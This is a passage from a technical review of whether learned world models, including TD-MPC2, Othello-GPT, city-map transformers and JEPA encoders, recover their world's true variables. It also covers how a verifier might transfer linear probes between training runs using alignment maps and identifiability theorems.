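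Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider write in their abstract that none of the models solves its task by faithfully modelling the environment. But LeWorldModel solved CartPole with an LRC of 99.9% when given true states, so the claim is too broad. The failures are mainly in models that start from images, and the experiments suggest two causes. One is that a single image doesn't show velocity. Supplying velocity raised TD-MPC2's ten-step LRC from 29.6% to 80.8% when the model saw three frames, but it did not help DreamerV3. The other is that the relation between image and state is nonlinear. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider passed the true state through invertible scrambling layers, which lose no information, LeWorldModel solved the task with one layer but not with two or three.

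Probes can miss such failures entirely. In a control experiment, the two researchers kept the true state as the latent and added noise only to the transitions. Probe R² stayed at 1 while LRC and reward fell. They present their results as counterexamples from simple, deterministic tasks and do not claim that every latent world model fails in the same way.

### Five runs of a pendulum model

In *Recovered or Memorized?*, Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's predictions reflect the dynamics or only reproduce similar memorised trajectories. They trained 35 TD-MPC2 models on a pendulum, using five seeds in each of seven settings. They fitted a separate linear map and shift from latents to observations for each seed, so each run could use its own coordinates. Their score is 1 for a perfect trajectory and 0 for one that is no more accurate than predicting no movement. They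 compared each model with the best of several baselines, including a memoriser that looks up the closest stored state.

At ten steps, the default setting averaged 0.58 against the memoriser's 0.28, and six of the seven settings were significantly better than their baselines. Two settings were significantly better at five steps, and none were at 25. Scores could also vary widely between runs in the same setting. Without data augmentation, the ten-step average was 0.40, with a standard error of 0.14, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.32 across the five seeds.

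The fitted maps were good enough to follow a trajectory for ten steps but not to predict the effect of editing the latents. Francisco and colleagues changed the latents along the directions to which the encoder was most sensitive and compared the predicted response with the simulator's. An error of 1 is as bad as predicting no response. With the default setting, the error averaged 1.00 at five steps, 1.61 at ten and 2.09 at 25, and it was above 1 for every setting at the two longer horizons. They acknowledge that the relevant dynamics might be nonlinear or lie outside the directions they tested.

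### Codes with arbitrary labels

IRIS and DreamerV3 both use discrete latents, for which "the same coordinates" means something different. *Neural Language of Thought Models* (2024) describes the usual method. A model keeps K prototype vectors e₁ to e_K and replaces an encoder output z with the nearest one, whose number is

k = argmin_j ‖z − e_j‖.

A code's number is only its position in the list of prototypes. If a developer swaps prototypes 3 and 7 and updates the rest of the model to match, every prediction stays the same. Four codes can be numbered in 24 ways, and 512 codes in 512 factorial ways. The order of the numbers has no meaning, so code 5 does not lie between codes 4 and 6, and the numbers do not define a direction. The prototype vectors do have coordinates, and a linear probe on IRIS uses vectors rather than code numbers.

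Two runs can also divide situations differently. If one has codes for "ball on the left" and "ball on the right" and the other has codes for "ball near" and "ball far", no relabelling makes them match.

Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of difference in *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies*. Their codes steer a robot's policy rather than represent a world model's latent state, but the codes' labels are arbitrary in the same way. A simulated four-legged robot can walk to any of four goals, and a steering network learns, without goal labels, to select among them using four codes. The researchers trained the network with three seeds, ran each version for 1,024 episodes with the same sequence of codes, and recorded which goal the robot approached in each episode.

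| Runs compared | Normalised mutual information | Adjusted Rand index | Share of codes with the same main goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.50 |

The first two scores measure whether the runs group the episodes in the same way, regardless of labels. Runs 1 and 2 agreed perfectly on the groups, but every code led to a different goal in run 2 than in run 1. Run 3 used two codes for the same goal, which lowered its scores. The last column averages 0.17, and random labels would average 0.25, so there is no sign that a code keeps its meaning from one run to another. This is easy to repair with four codes, because a verifier can try each one in the new run and see where the robot goes. With 512 codes, the verifier needs situations that use all of them.

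Such a repair also assumes that a code means the same thing everywhere. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that learned action codes match the true actions up to relabelling, and that the relabelling is the same throughout any connected set of observations. It could differ between disconnected sets, such as two unrelated game levels. *Brain-Aligned Latent Actions* (2026) reports that changing the seed changes the action vocabulary of a model that learns its codes from video.

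Labels can differ even within one model. *Perfect Reconstruction Cannot Show Whether Two Codebooks on a VAE's Latent Space* (2026) points out that a system may use one rule to assign codes when it encodes and another when it interprets the decoder's output, so a latent written as code i may not be read back as code i.

### A common tool for different architectures

Researchers have usually had to rewrite their probes and interventions for each architecture. *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) presents WorldModelLens, an open-source library meant to avoid this. For each architecture, a short piece of code supplies four operations: encode an observation, advance the latent, set the initial state and draw a sample. It also declares optional parts, such as a decoder or reward predictor. Analyses such as probing, activation editing and CKA use only these operations.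 The library covers nine models, including IRIS, TD-MPC2 and three versions of Dreamer.

Challagundla and colleagues have so far demonstrated the full set of analyses only on I-JEPA, an image model, and some of the other models are reimplementations without the original trained weights. On I-JEPA, they ranked image patches by how much attention each received and by how much each affected the prediction. The two rankings showed no reliable agreement in three of four layers, so IRIS's attention heads may not be a reliable guide to which screen regions are important.

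WorldModelLens standardises how a researcher accesses a latent, but not what each coordinate represents. The expression z[0:10] selects the first ten latent dimensions of any supported model. Those dimensions might include the ball's position in one run and the lighting in the next, so moving a probe between the two still requires paired states and an alignment map.

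## Othello boards and city maps: the same known world learned many times

A short program can generate the whole world of the board game Othello, or of geometry questions about cities on a flat map, which makes it easy to produce paired states with known descriptions. The models in this section are transformers that predict the next symbol in a sequence. Their training data contain only moves, or questions and answers, not the board or the cities' coordinates.

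### One board, two descriptions

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. After training, its top-ranked move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. They then fitted probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of the squares at every layer, compared with about 27% for an untrained network. A small neural probe misclassified 1.7% at its best layer. The researchers concluded that the model represents the board, but nonlinearly.

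In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg used the same trained network but labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the current player's point of view. The current player is Black on odd turns and White on even ones. A linear probe for these labels was 99.6% accurate at its best layer, while a linear probe for black and white reached only 75%.

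Algebra explains the gap. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. A disc's colour is the product m·t, with +1 for black. A direction that encodes m therefore gives the right colour on Black's turns and the wrong one on White's, and no weighted sum of m and t equals their product in all four cases. A linear probe for colour can still recognise empty squares, which make up about half the board on average over a game. If it gets those right and guesses the rest, it scores about 75%.

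Nanda and colleagues also checked that the model uses these directions. They added a vector to the latents to turn a disc from "yours" into "mine", then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the edit to 0.10. This is better evidence than the IRIS experiment, because the predictions changed in the way the rules require. But the board does not explain every prediction, because late in the game the model often computed all the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the full board.

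The choice of concept can therefore hide structure that two runs share. A verifier who tested two Othello models with linear probes for disc colour might get 75% accuracy on both and conclude that neither has a usable direction for the discs. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". Fitting an alignment map requires paired states but no labels, so it avoids the problem at first, but the verifier still has to choose a concept to read from the translated latents.

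*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same accuracies for "mine" and "yours", from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in the last. Linear probes worked even on a single-layer version of Othello-GPT. As with IRIS and DIAMOND, the probes were fitted separately, so their accuracy doesn't show whether the directions match.

### Mapping one Othello model onto another

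In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and compared latents directly by fitting maps between the final layers of several pairs. The models in this comparison had no earlier training on language, and each was trained on 20,000 games.

They fitted the maps with and without paired latents. For the paired method, they ran both models on the same positions from 1,000 games and aligned the latents using Procrustes. For the unpaired method, they trained a second network to distinguish translated latents from real ones, adjusted the map to make the two harder to distinguish, and then refined the map with Procrustes. The table gives the average cosine similarity between translated and actual latents, where 100% means they point in the same direction.

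| Models | Championship games, with pairs | Random games, with pairs | Championship games, without pairs | Random games, without pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and Bart | 81.4% | 93.1% | 80.3% | 91.3% |
| GPT-2 and T5 | 83.0% | 85.0% | 76.4% | 80.1% |
| Bart and T5 | 69.2% | 84.5% | 85.2% | 81.1% |
| GPT-2 and Mistral | 90.3% | 77.2% | 80.3% | 82.6% |
| Bart and Mistral | 88.0% | 79.1% | 96.1% | 97.2% |
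| LlaMa-2 and Mistral | 80.1% | 74.2% | 76.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen2.5 and LlaMa-2 | 84.2% | 80.1% | 81.3% | 84.9% |

Yuan and Søgaard read these scores as evidence that different architectures learn similar board features. If they do, a verifier could sometimes work without paired states. But the scores have no clear baseline. Suppose every latent in a model is the sum of a fixed vector of length 2 and a perpendicular part of length 1 that depends on the position. Two latents whose variable parts are unrelated still have a cosine similarity of 0.80, which is close to the average in the table. The table doesn't include scores for shuffled positions or untrained networks, which would show how much of the similarity comes from a fixed vector like this.

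The result for Bart and Mistral on random games adds to the doubt, because the method without pairs scored 97.2% and the method with pairs only 79.1%, even though the method with pairs had strictly more information about which latents belong together. The models also still played poorly. After training on 20,000 random games, their top-ranked moves were illegal 24% to 38% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% after training on the full data. A stronger test would transfer a "mine or yours" probe between the fully trained models and count the squares it classifies correctly.

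### Seven kinds of question about one map

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) varied the training task and the seed while keeping the world fixed. The world consists of the flattened coordinates of 5,075 real cities. Each city's name is a random number that gives no clue to its location. For the distance task, a line of training data might give the distance between cities 0865 and 4879 as 769. The other six tasks are to work out a triangle's area, an angle, a compass direction, a perimeter, whether a city lies inside the outline of several others, and whether two line segments cross.

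Park trained small six-layer transformers on each task alone, with three seeds, and took a latent of 256 numbers for each city from layer 5. The latents formed a different shape for each task: threads for distance, a two-dimensional sheet for angle, separate clusters for compass direction, and a diffuse cloud for the inside task. These shapes were broadly the same across seeds. A linear probe could recover the cities' coordinates for every task except crossing, which the model failed to learn when trained on it alone.

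CKA similarity was much less consistent. It fell as low as 0.48 between models trained on different single tasks and varied markedly even between seeds of the same task. Training on two tasks raised it above 0.84 for every combination Park compared, and to at least 0.89 between seeds of the same combination. Models with no task in common averaged about 0.85 in layers 4 to 6, whether they had learned two tasks or three.

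Part of this rise may come from amplifying a map that was already there. *Multi-Task Pretraining Drives Representational Convergence*, a companion paper, reports that all the models contain a linear map of the world and that training on several tasks amplifies it until it dominates the directions of highest variance. CKA gives more weight to high-variance directions, so amplification alone can raise the score.

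Suppose two runs share an identical two-dimensional map, with equal variance in both dimensions, and each run's remaining variance is split equally among ten directions unrelated to anything in the other run. CKA is 0.48 if the map accounts for 30% of each run's variance and 0.85 if it accounts for 52%. In both cases, a linear probe could recover the cities' positions perfectly, and a regression could translate the map perfectly from one run to the other. For a verifier interested only in position, the lower score would understate what the runs share.

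### Whether more tasks leave fewer possible maps

Park presents the result as evidence for the Multitask Scaling Hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, models that have to solve more tasks are more likely to end up with similar representations, because fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few. It is one proposed explanation for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that the representations of different large models are becoming alike.

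Some city tasks narrow the possible maps more than others. Correct distances determine a map except for a shift, rotation or reflection. Correct angles also leave its scale open. The inside and crossing tasks leave much more open, because any invertible linear transformation keeps straight lines straight and inside points inside. Compass directions rule out rotations and reflections, so a single map that answers both distance and compass questions correctly can differ from the true one only by a shift.

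However, these constraints apply to the map that the answers imply, and a model can store that map in many forms. Later layers can undo an uneven stretch of the layer-5 latents, just as a predictor can undo a matrix A, so adding tasks would not rule out a stretch that lowers CKA. If runs converge on one form, something in training must also favour it, perhaps because it is easier to learn.

*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) proves a more precise version of the link between tasks and representations. In its setup, the true state is a point in D dimensions, and a model receives noisy, distorted measurements of it. Each task is to determine which side of a flat boundary the point lies on. If the model gives the correct probability for every task, and the boundaries face in at least D independent directions, then the model's latent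 must encode the best estimate μ of the point.

The proof uses the fact that a probability reveals a distance. For a boundary with unit normal c and offset b, after t measurements with noise σ, the probability that the point lies on the positive side is

P = Φ(√t (cᵀμ − b)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take the boundaries x = 0 and y = 0, and let σ/√t be 1. Probabilities of 0.84 and 0.16 then place the estimate at (1, −1). Without noise, both probabilities would be 0 or 1 and would reveal only the side. Vafidis and colleagues also prove that if the model's outputs pass through a sigmoid-like function, the estimate is approximately a weighted sum of the latent's coordinates. They confirmed the predictions in recurrent networks and GPT-2 transformers.

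The theorem thus guarantees a working linear probe for each competent run, but the probe's weights may differ between runs. It also doesn't determine what else the latent contains or how much variance the estimate accounts for. This is consistent with Park's single-task models, which had readable coordinates but low CKA.

Park's design limits how far the experiment supports the general argument. All the models process one kind of data with one architecture, as Park acknowledges, so the experiment can't show that different architectures converge. In layers 4 to 6, the similarity also stopped rising after two tasks, at a level that still allows differences between the models.

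Models trained on more tasks also saw more distinct data. Every model processed 42 million rows, but each task contributed one million distinct rows, so a single-task model went through its data 42 times and a two-task model 21 times. Park argues that task diversity caused the convergence, since single-task models also reached high accuracy and their representations had stopped changing. A single-task model trained on two million distinct rows would test this more directly.

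### 278 runs with the same seven tasks

In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 models on all seven tasks, varying only the initial weights and the order of the data. The models' final losses were within 5% of each other. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model on a new task, the signed angle between two line segments. The four cities in each fine-tuning question were either all from the Americas or all from the rest of the world. The test questions mixed the two groups.

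Accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only 15 runs reached 0.30, and 216 fell below 0.205, the threshold for any sign of generalisation. Pretraining loss and accuracy on unmixed questions (median 0.89) were both poor predictors of which runs would succeed.

To test whether the representation was responsible, Yang and Park trained two poor runs to copy the layer-5 latents of a good one, by adding the loss

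‖h_B(x) − h_A(x)‖²,

where h_A and h_B are the two runs' latents for the same input. They kept this loss on during fine-tuning. Accuracy on the mixed questions rose to 0.28 and 0.27. When they trained the poor runs to copy the good run's outputs instead, the outputs agreed more closely but accuracy stayed at 0.07. Copying latents also helped in two language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, but only in the deep layers.

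Training on the same seven tasks therefore didn't make the runs interchangeable. If these runs are as similar by CKA as Park's two-task models, CKA doesn't detect a difference that affects what a model can learn later. The copying experiment also suggests a way to create shared coordinates on purpose. The copying loss is zero only if both runs give every input the same latent, which is the strictest level of sameness. Yang and Park measured fine-tuning accuracy rather than probe transfer, so we don't know how close their copied runs came to having identical latents.

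### Adding cities to a finished map

Park also tested whether a trained model can learn new places by adding 100 invented cities, called Atlantis, in the middle of the Atlantic. Adding them changed none of the old answers. Park fine-tuned the seven-task model on 100,000 examples of a single task that involved the new cities, mixed with some of the original data to prevent forgetting. After fine-tuning on angles, the model could use the new cities in all seven tasks, but after fine-tuning on distances, it could use them only in distance questions.

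Park then fine-tuned the model on every pair of tasks. Pairs that included the distance task did worse than the better of their two tasks did alone. If the benefits of the two tasks simply added, each pair should have done at least as well.

The latents showed a similar failure. In each fine-tuned model, Park fitted a coordinate probe to 4,000 of the old cities and applied it to Atlantis. The errors were nearly ten times larger when distance was one of the fine-tuning tasks, although the probe still worked on old cities it had not been fitted to. The lay summary of *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* describes the new cities as landing in a "disconnected corner" of the map. A model trained with Atlantis from the start placed those cities as accurately as any others, so their geographic location was not the cause. A model with about four times as many parameters still generalised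 poorly after fine-tuning on task pairs that included distance.

Park calls tasks such as distance "divergent", meaning that models trained on them alone have low CKA with models trained on other tasks. Only the distance task clearly fits that description in this experiment, which is too little to establish that low CKA predicts the problem in general. Park describes the link as correlational.

Yang and Park found a related failure in models whose pretraining data never connected the Americas with the rest of the world. These models learned two separate maps, with little to fix their relative position. Fine-tuning on questions that connected the two regions blurred the maps into each other without joining them, and none of 25 runs passed the threshold for generalisation. Copying latents from a model trained on mixed data helped the two maps join.

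After an update, a verifier therefore can't assume that one probe covers everything in the model. A probe can pass every test on old cities and still misplace the new ones. An alignment map between the old and new versions can fail in the same way if the verifier fits it only to old cities. Adding Atlantis cities to the paired states would not solve this, because the old version never learned where they are and has no correct latents to match. The verifier needs the true positions of some new cities to test the probe on them. If the probe fails, fitting a separate one is difficult, because 100 cities are too few to determine the weights for 256 coordinates without further assumptions.

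The old cities' coordinates may also move. Park fitted the probes after fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show whether a probe from before the update would still work. Yang and Park found that the models whose parameters changed most during ordinary fine-tuning tended to generalise worst (r = −0.40). When they added a penalty for changing the representation, models with good maps still learned the new task, while those with poor maps learned less of it. Such a penalty should make an old probe more likely to keep working after an update, but some models might then fail to learn what the update was meant to teach.

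## A theorem for JEPA encoders: recovery of the world's variables up to rotation

The theorem of Vafidis and colleagues guarantees a linear probe for models trained to answer many questions about the state of their world. A JEPA encoder instead learns from pairs of frames, without labels for the ball's position or anything else. Klindt and colleagues worked out conditions under which such an encoder still recovers the world's variables, and their result also determines how two training runs relate to each other.

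### Why observations alone are not enough

Let z be the list of variables that describe a scene, such as the ball's position and the lamp's brightness. The camera turns them into a frame x = g(z), where g is unknown and nonlinear, and the encoder turns the frame into a latent f(x). The composition h(z) = f(g(z)) therefore maps the true variables to the latent. We want to know what h looks like after training.

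Independent component analysis (ICA) studies how to recover independent variables from mixtures of them. The standard example is separating two voices recorded by two microphones. In 1999, Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed that the problem has no unique solution for nonlinear mixtures without further assumptions.

In a test case from Klindt and colleagues, two independent Gaussian variables form a round cloud of states, and a map rotates each state around the centre by an angle of π times its distance from the centre. The state (0.5, 0) makes a quarter turn to (0, 0.5), (1, 0) makes a half turn to (−1, 0), and (2, 0) makes a full turn back to where it started. The rotated states have exactly the same Gaussian distribution, so their two coordinates are still independent, but a straight line through the centre has become a spiral. We therefore cannot tell from any statistic of single-frame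 latents whether a model has learned the original variables or the twisted ones.

Pairs of consecutive frames contain more information, because the ball's next position depends on its current one. With these pairs, we can aim for linear identifiability, which guarantees that training recovers the true variables up to a linear transformation, so that h(z) = Az for some invertible matrix A. Geoffrey Roeder, Luke Metz and Durk Kingma stated this property for learned representations in 2021. When it holds, a linear probe can recover every variable in z exactly.

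### The assumed world and the training loss

Klindt and colleagues make three assumptions about the world. The variables are independent of one another, and so are their changes. Both frames of a pair follow the same distribution. Each variable's next value is a function of its current value plus independent noise. For their main theorem, they also assume that every variable is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and that it changes according to

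z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the same for all variables. At ρ = 0.9, a ball that is 2 standard deviations to the right of centre will on average be 1.8 to the right in the next frame.

LeJEPA trains an encoder, without a predictor, to give both frames of a pair similar latents by minimising the average of ‖h(z′) − h(z)‖². A second term, SIGReg, prevents collapse by pushing the latents towards a standard Gaussian distribution. If SIGReg succeeds, each of the N latent coordinates has variance 1, and the loss becomes 2N minus twice the sum of each coordinate's correlation with itself between frames. Minimising the loss then means finding the N most stable features of the world.

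According to Theorem 1, if there are as many latent coordinates as variables, the loss is at least 2(1 − ρ)N. It reaches this minimum only if h(z) = Qz, where Q is an orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection). The latents then change from frame to frame by the same rule as the variables. The researchers checked their proofs with the proof checker Lean, taking several standard results as axioms.

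### Why a curved feature loses to a straight one

The proof uses Hermite polynomials to split every feature into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. The first three polynomials are z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. For a Gaussian variable, the Hermite polynomials are uncorrelated with one another, and any feature with finite variance is a constant plus a weighted sum of them.

In the next frame, the average value of the polynomial of degree d is ρᵈ times its current value. For example, if z = 2 and ρ = 0.9, the quadratic polynomial is now 2² − 1 = 3. In the next frame, z′ has mean 1.8 and variance 0.19, so z′² averages 3.24 + 0.19 = 3.43 and the polynomial averages 2.43, which is 0.81 times 3. On average, the linear polynomial keeps 90% of its value, the quadratic 81% and the cubic 73%.

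Parts of different degrees also don't correlate between frames. A feature's correlation between frames is therefore a weighted average,

w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …,

where w₁, w₂ and so on are the shares of its variance in each part. A feature that is 90% linear and 10% quadratic correlates at 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.891, while a purely linear feature correlates at 0.9. Any curvature lowers the correlation, so at the optimum each latent coordinate is a weighted sum of the true variables. Because the coordinates must also be uncorrelated and have variance 1, the weights form an orthogonal matrix. This last step requires only the variances and correlations to be right, not the full Gaussian shape.

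The penalty for curvature is small, however. The curved feature in the example raises the loss by only 0.018. Theorem 3 turns such an excess into a limit on the error. Let δ be the amount by which the loss exceeds the minimum for latents with the same variance, let ε measure how far their covariance matrix is from the identity, and let D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)). There is then an orthogonal Q for which the average of ‖h(z) − Qz‖² is at most

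D + (ε + D)².

With δ = 0.018 and ρ = 0.9, D is 0.1, exactly the quadratic share of the feature above. At ρ = 0.99, the same excess loss gives D = 0.91, so the theorem would allow almost all of that coordinate's variance to be nonlinear. If the variables barely change between frames, the training loss has to be much closer to its minimum for the theorem to be useful.

### What follows for two runs

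Suppose two runs both reach the optimum, so that h₁ = Q₁z and h₂ = Q₂z. The transpose Q₁ᵀ undoes Q₁, which gives z = Q₁ᵀh₁ and therefore

h₂ = Q₂Q₁ᵀh₁.

The alignment map W = Q₂Q₁ᵀ is orthogonal, so distances and angles between latent states are the same in both runs, but the axes differ. A verifier can convert run 1's probe *a* into the probe Wa for run 2, but still needs the same states encoded by both runs to find W. With 384 latent coordinates, W has 73,536 free values, about half as many as a general matrix of that size.

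The two runs need not use the same camera. The theorem concerns h, which already includes g, so it applies whether the camera is on the left or the right of the table, provided that its view reveals all the variables. The same derivation then connects the two runs. If the knife is hidden from the right-hand camera, run 2 cannot recover the knife's position and the argument fails.

Errors in the two runs can add up. If the average squared distance from a rotation of the true variables is E₁ in run 1 and E₂ in run 2, the average squared error of translating between the two runs' representations is at most (√E₁ + √E₂)². If the two errors are equal, this bound is four times the error of either run.

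Theorem 4 applies the same geometry to planning. If plans are scored only by quantities that rotation preserves, such as the distance to a goal, planning with the latents gives the same actions as planning with the true variables. The goal must be a latent from the same run, since a goal copied from run 1 into run 2 would represent a different state. The theorem also assumes that the effects of actions are represented correctly in latent space. Klindt and colleagues point out that a model must learn those effects from data and that they have not proved it will.

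### Tests with simulated variables

In the simulations, the researchers generated Gaussian variables, scrambled them with a nonlinear function and trained encoders on the scrambled data. A linear map from the latents to the true variables had an R² above 0.999 for every number of variables from 2 to 2,048. Without an encoder, a linear map from the scrambled data already had an R² of 0.73 to 0.78.

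This test was easy in one respect, because the encoder's architecture matched the inverse of the scrambling function and so could certainly represent the solution. With a general-purpose network and eight variables, R² was still 0.989. VICReg, a regulariser that controls only variances and correlations, did as well as SIGReg, as we would expect from the proof.

With 4,096 variables and batches of 256 examples, R² dropped to 0.66. Batches of 1,024 restored it to 0.9994. Klindt and colleagues explain that a batch smaller than the number of coordinates cannot determine all their correlations. That can't be the full explanation, since batches of 256 worked with 2,048 variables. The researchers say they have not determined the batch size at which recovery begins to fail.

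The balance between the two parts of the loss also matters. In tests with two variables, giving SIGReg half of the total weight produced Gaussian latents that were almost unrelated to the true variables (R² near 0). Checking only that the latents are Gaussian would not reveal this failure.

A developer rarely knows how many variables the world has, so the researchers tried encoders with too few coordinates. When the world had eight variables and the encoder had four coordinates, the encoder preserved a four-dimensional part of the state nearly intact and dropped the rest, which gave an overall R² of 0.49. The researchers leave open which part an encoder keeps. If all variables change at the same rate, the loss is the same for every choice, so two runs might keep different parts. If both parts were chosen at random, one run's latents would predict only half of the other's variance on average.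 A verifier might then find the ball's position in one run but not in the other, even though both had reached the lowest possible loss.

Giving the encoder too many coordinates caused a different problem in one of two tests. When it had three or more coordinates for the spiral world's two variables, it filled the extra ones with nonlinear functions of those variables. The variables could still be read from the latents, with an R² of at least 0.93, but a linear function of the variables explained only 61% to 73% of the variance in the latents.

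World models for planning usually have a predictor, which the theorem leaves out. Adding one made little difference in the simulations. R² was 0.989 without a predictor, 0.987 with a linear one and 0.988 with a small neural network. The linear predictor also learned to multiply each latent by almost exactly ρ. A neural predictor isn't guaranteed to do this, because it could compensate for a nonlinear distortion in the encoder without raising the loss.

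### A simulated arm with two joints

Klindt and colleagues also trained encoders on 64 × 64 images of Reacher, a simulated robot arm whose pose depends on a shoulder angle and a wrist angle. Each encoder had two latent coordinates. Some encoders learned from poses drawn from the Gaussian world of Theorem 1. Others learned from pairs of images taken 1 to 64 frames apart while a trained policy moved the arm.

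The table gives R² for the best regulariser setting in each condition. The second column is the share of the latents' variance that a linear function of the angles explains. The last two columns give the R² of a linear probe that predicts each angle from the latents. If the latents were a perfect rotation of the angles, every R² would be 1.

| Training pairs | Latents from angles | Shoulder from latents | Wrist from latents |
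|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian poses, ρ = 0.99 | 0.95 | about 0.95 | about 0.95 |
| Policy, 1 frame apart | −0.39 | 0.71 | −0.03 |
| Policy, 8 frames apart | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Policy, 16 frames apart | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Policy, 64 frames apart | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

With data from the policy, the angles never explained more than 0.50 of the latents. Probes on the same latents could still be useful, scoring 0.80 and 0.78 at eight frames apart. Those scores matter to a verifier who only wants to read the angles, but one who wants to edit a latent or use distances between latents also needs the second column to be high.

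The researchers see the low scores as consistent with Theorem 2, under which linear recovery fails for non-Gaussian variables. But they acknowledge that the policy's data differ from the world the theorem assumes in several ways at once. One difference has little to do with the shape of the distribution. About 14% of the shoulder angles lie more than half a turn from zero, and an arm turned by 3.5 radians looks exactly like one turned by −2.78, so no encoder can recover from the image which angle produced it. The scoring also favoured the encoders trained on Gaussian poses, because the researchers tested every encoder on the same 10,000 images of Gaussian poses.

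The wrist also moved faster than the shoulder, whereas the theorem needs all variables to change at similar rates. Otherwise, a nonlinear function of a slow variable can be more stable than a fast variable. Suppose the ball's position has a correlation of 0.99 between frames and the lamp's brightness has 0.95. A quadratic feature of the ball's position then has a correlation of 0.99² ≈ 0.98, so an encoder with two coordinates would use both for the ball and ignore the lamp. Klindt and colleagues confirmed this effect in a simulation. It might have contributed to the arm's results at eight frames apart, where the shoulder's correlation was 0.992 and the wrist's was 0.982, because 0.992² ≈ 0.984. At 64 frames apart, the correlations were 0.915 and 0.863, so the shoulder's quadratic feature would be less stable than the wrist's angle (0.915² ≈ 0.837). The score was still only 0.44, so the difference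 in speed can't be the only cause.

They recommend collecting data through exploration that resembles a random walk in all directions, because this stays closer to the conditions of the theorem. A policy that pursues goals visits only some of the possible states.

### Are the world's variables Gaussian and independent?

Many variables are not Gaussian. The position of a ball on a table is bounded by the edges, a joint angle repeats after a full turn, and a door is often either open or shut. Theorem 2 shows that in worlds that satisfy the three assumptions, exact linear recovery at every optimum requires Gaussian variables. The opposite is true of linear ICA, where separation fails only when the variables are Gaussian.

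Klindt and colleagues reply that nobody can tell from observations alone whether the underlying variables are Gaussian. They consider the Gaussian the least committal choice because it has the highest entropy for a given mean and variance. They also argue that task-relevant variables often combine many small influences, and such sums tend towards a Gaussian. They call these "arguments rather than evidence" and add that Theorem 3 does not need them. However, Theorem 3 also assumes that the underlying variables are Gaussian, and relaxes only the conditions on the learned latents.

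In the paper's tests, recovery was best for Gaussian variables, but with SIGReg it stayed high for a broad range of other distributions. A simple case suggests why. A ball moves in small random steps and is equally likely to be anywhere between two edges, at −1 and 1. If its position is z, its most stable feature is sin(πz/2), which flattens near the edges. Moving the ball from the centre halfway to an edge changes this feature by 0.71, and moving it the rest of the way changes it by only 0.29. Linear recovery is therefore not exact, but a linear probe for the ball's position would still have an R² of about 0.99, missing only about 1% of the variance.

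Two runs can also differ by only a rotation when neither is linear in the true variables. In an appendix, the researchers sketch the case where all variables share the same non-Gaussian distribution and change in the same way. The encoder should then recover a curved version φ(z) of the variables, up to a rotation. Two runs would learn h₁ = Q₁φ(z) and h₂ = Q₂φ(z), so h₂ = Q₂Q₁ᵀh₁ by the same algebra as before. A verifier could use this rotation to convert probes from one run to the other, although no linear probe would be exact in either. The researchers leave a rigorous proof for future work and did not directly compare the latents of different seeds.

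Gaussian variables are not sufficient for linear recovery either, despite the claim in the paper's introduction that it holds "if and only if" the variables are Gaussian. The appendix gives a counterexample, which the researchers credit to Siddharth Ancha. Suppose that at each step, before the usual shrinking and noise, a variable changes sign if it is within one standard deviation of zero. It stays Gaussian and meets all three assumptions. But at ρ = 0.9, the linear feature correlates at only 0.54 between frames and the quadratic feature at 0.81, so a linear feature no longer gives the lowest loss. The researchers respond that no continuous process with constant noise produces such jumps over a short interval. Theorem 1 therefore depends on how the variables change as well as on how they are distributed.

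The independence assumption is a bigger problem for scenes with several objects. Two balls cannot occupy the same place, and a hand that pushes a ball moves along with it. Klindt and colleagues list variables that depend on each other as an open question.

For natural images, the true variables are unknown, so the researchers tested whether linear probes could read properties such as pose, pattern and background. Average accuracy over nine properties was 0.68 for LeJEPA, 0.59 for DINO and 0.63 for iBOT, all trained on the same images. Guessing would give 0.5. LeJEPA's lead fits the theory, but 0.68 is far from exact recovery.

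### Removing the whole rotation

Even in the ideal case, the remaining rotation can mix the cup's position with the knife's in a single latent coordinate. Zheng and colleagues aim to remove this rotation with DSReg (dependency-sparsity regularisation). Rotating the latents' Gaussian distribution leaves it unchanged, so they look at how the observations depend on the latents.

Suppose the lamp's brightness affects only pixel 1 and the ball's position affects only pixel 2, so there are two dependencies. If we rotate the latents by 45 degrees, each coordinate mixes lamp and ball and affects both pixels, so there are four. DSReg searches for the rotation with the fewest dependencies. It can do this after training, without labels, a decoder or any change to the encoder. At a sample of states, it uses neighbouring examples to fit a local linear map from latents to observations, then rotates the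 latents to minimise the sum of the absolute values of the maps' entries. If each effect in the example has size 1, this sum is 2 for the original variables and 2.83 after the 45-degree rotation.

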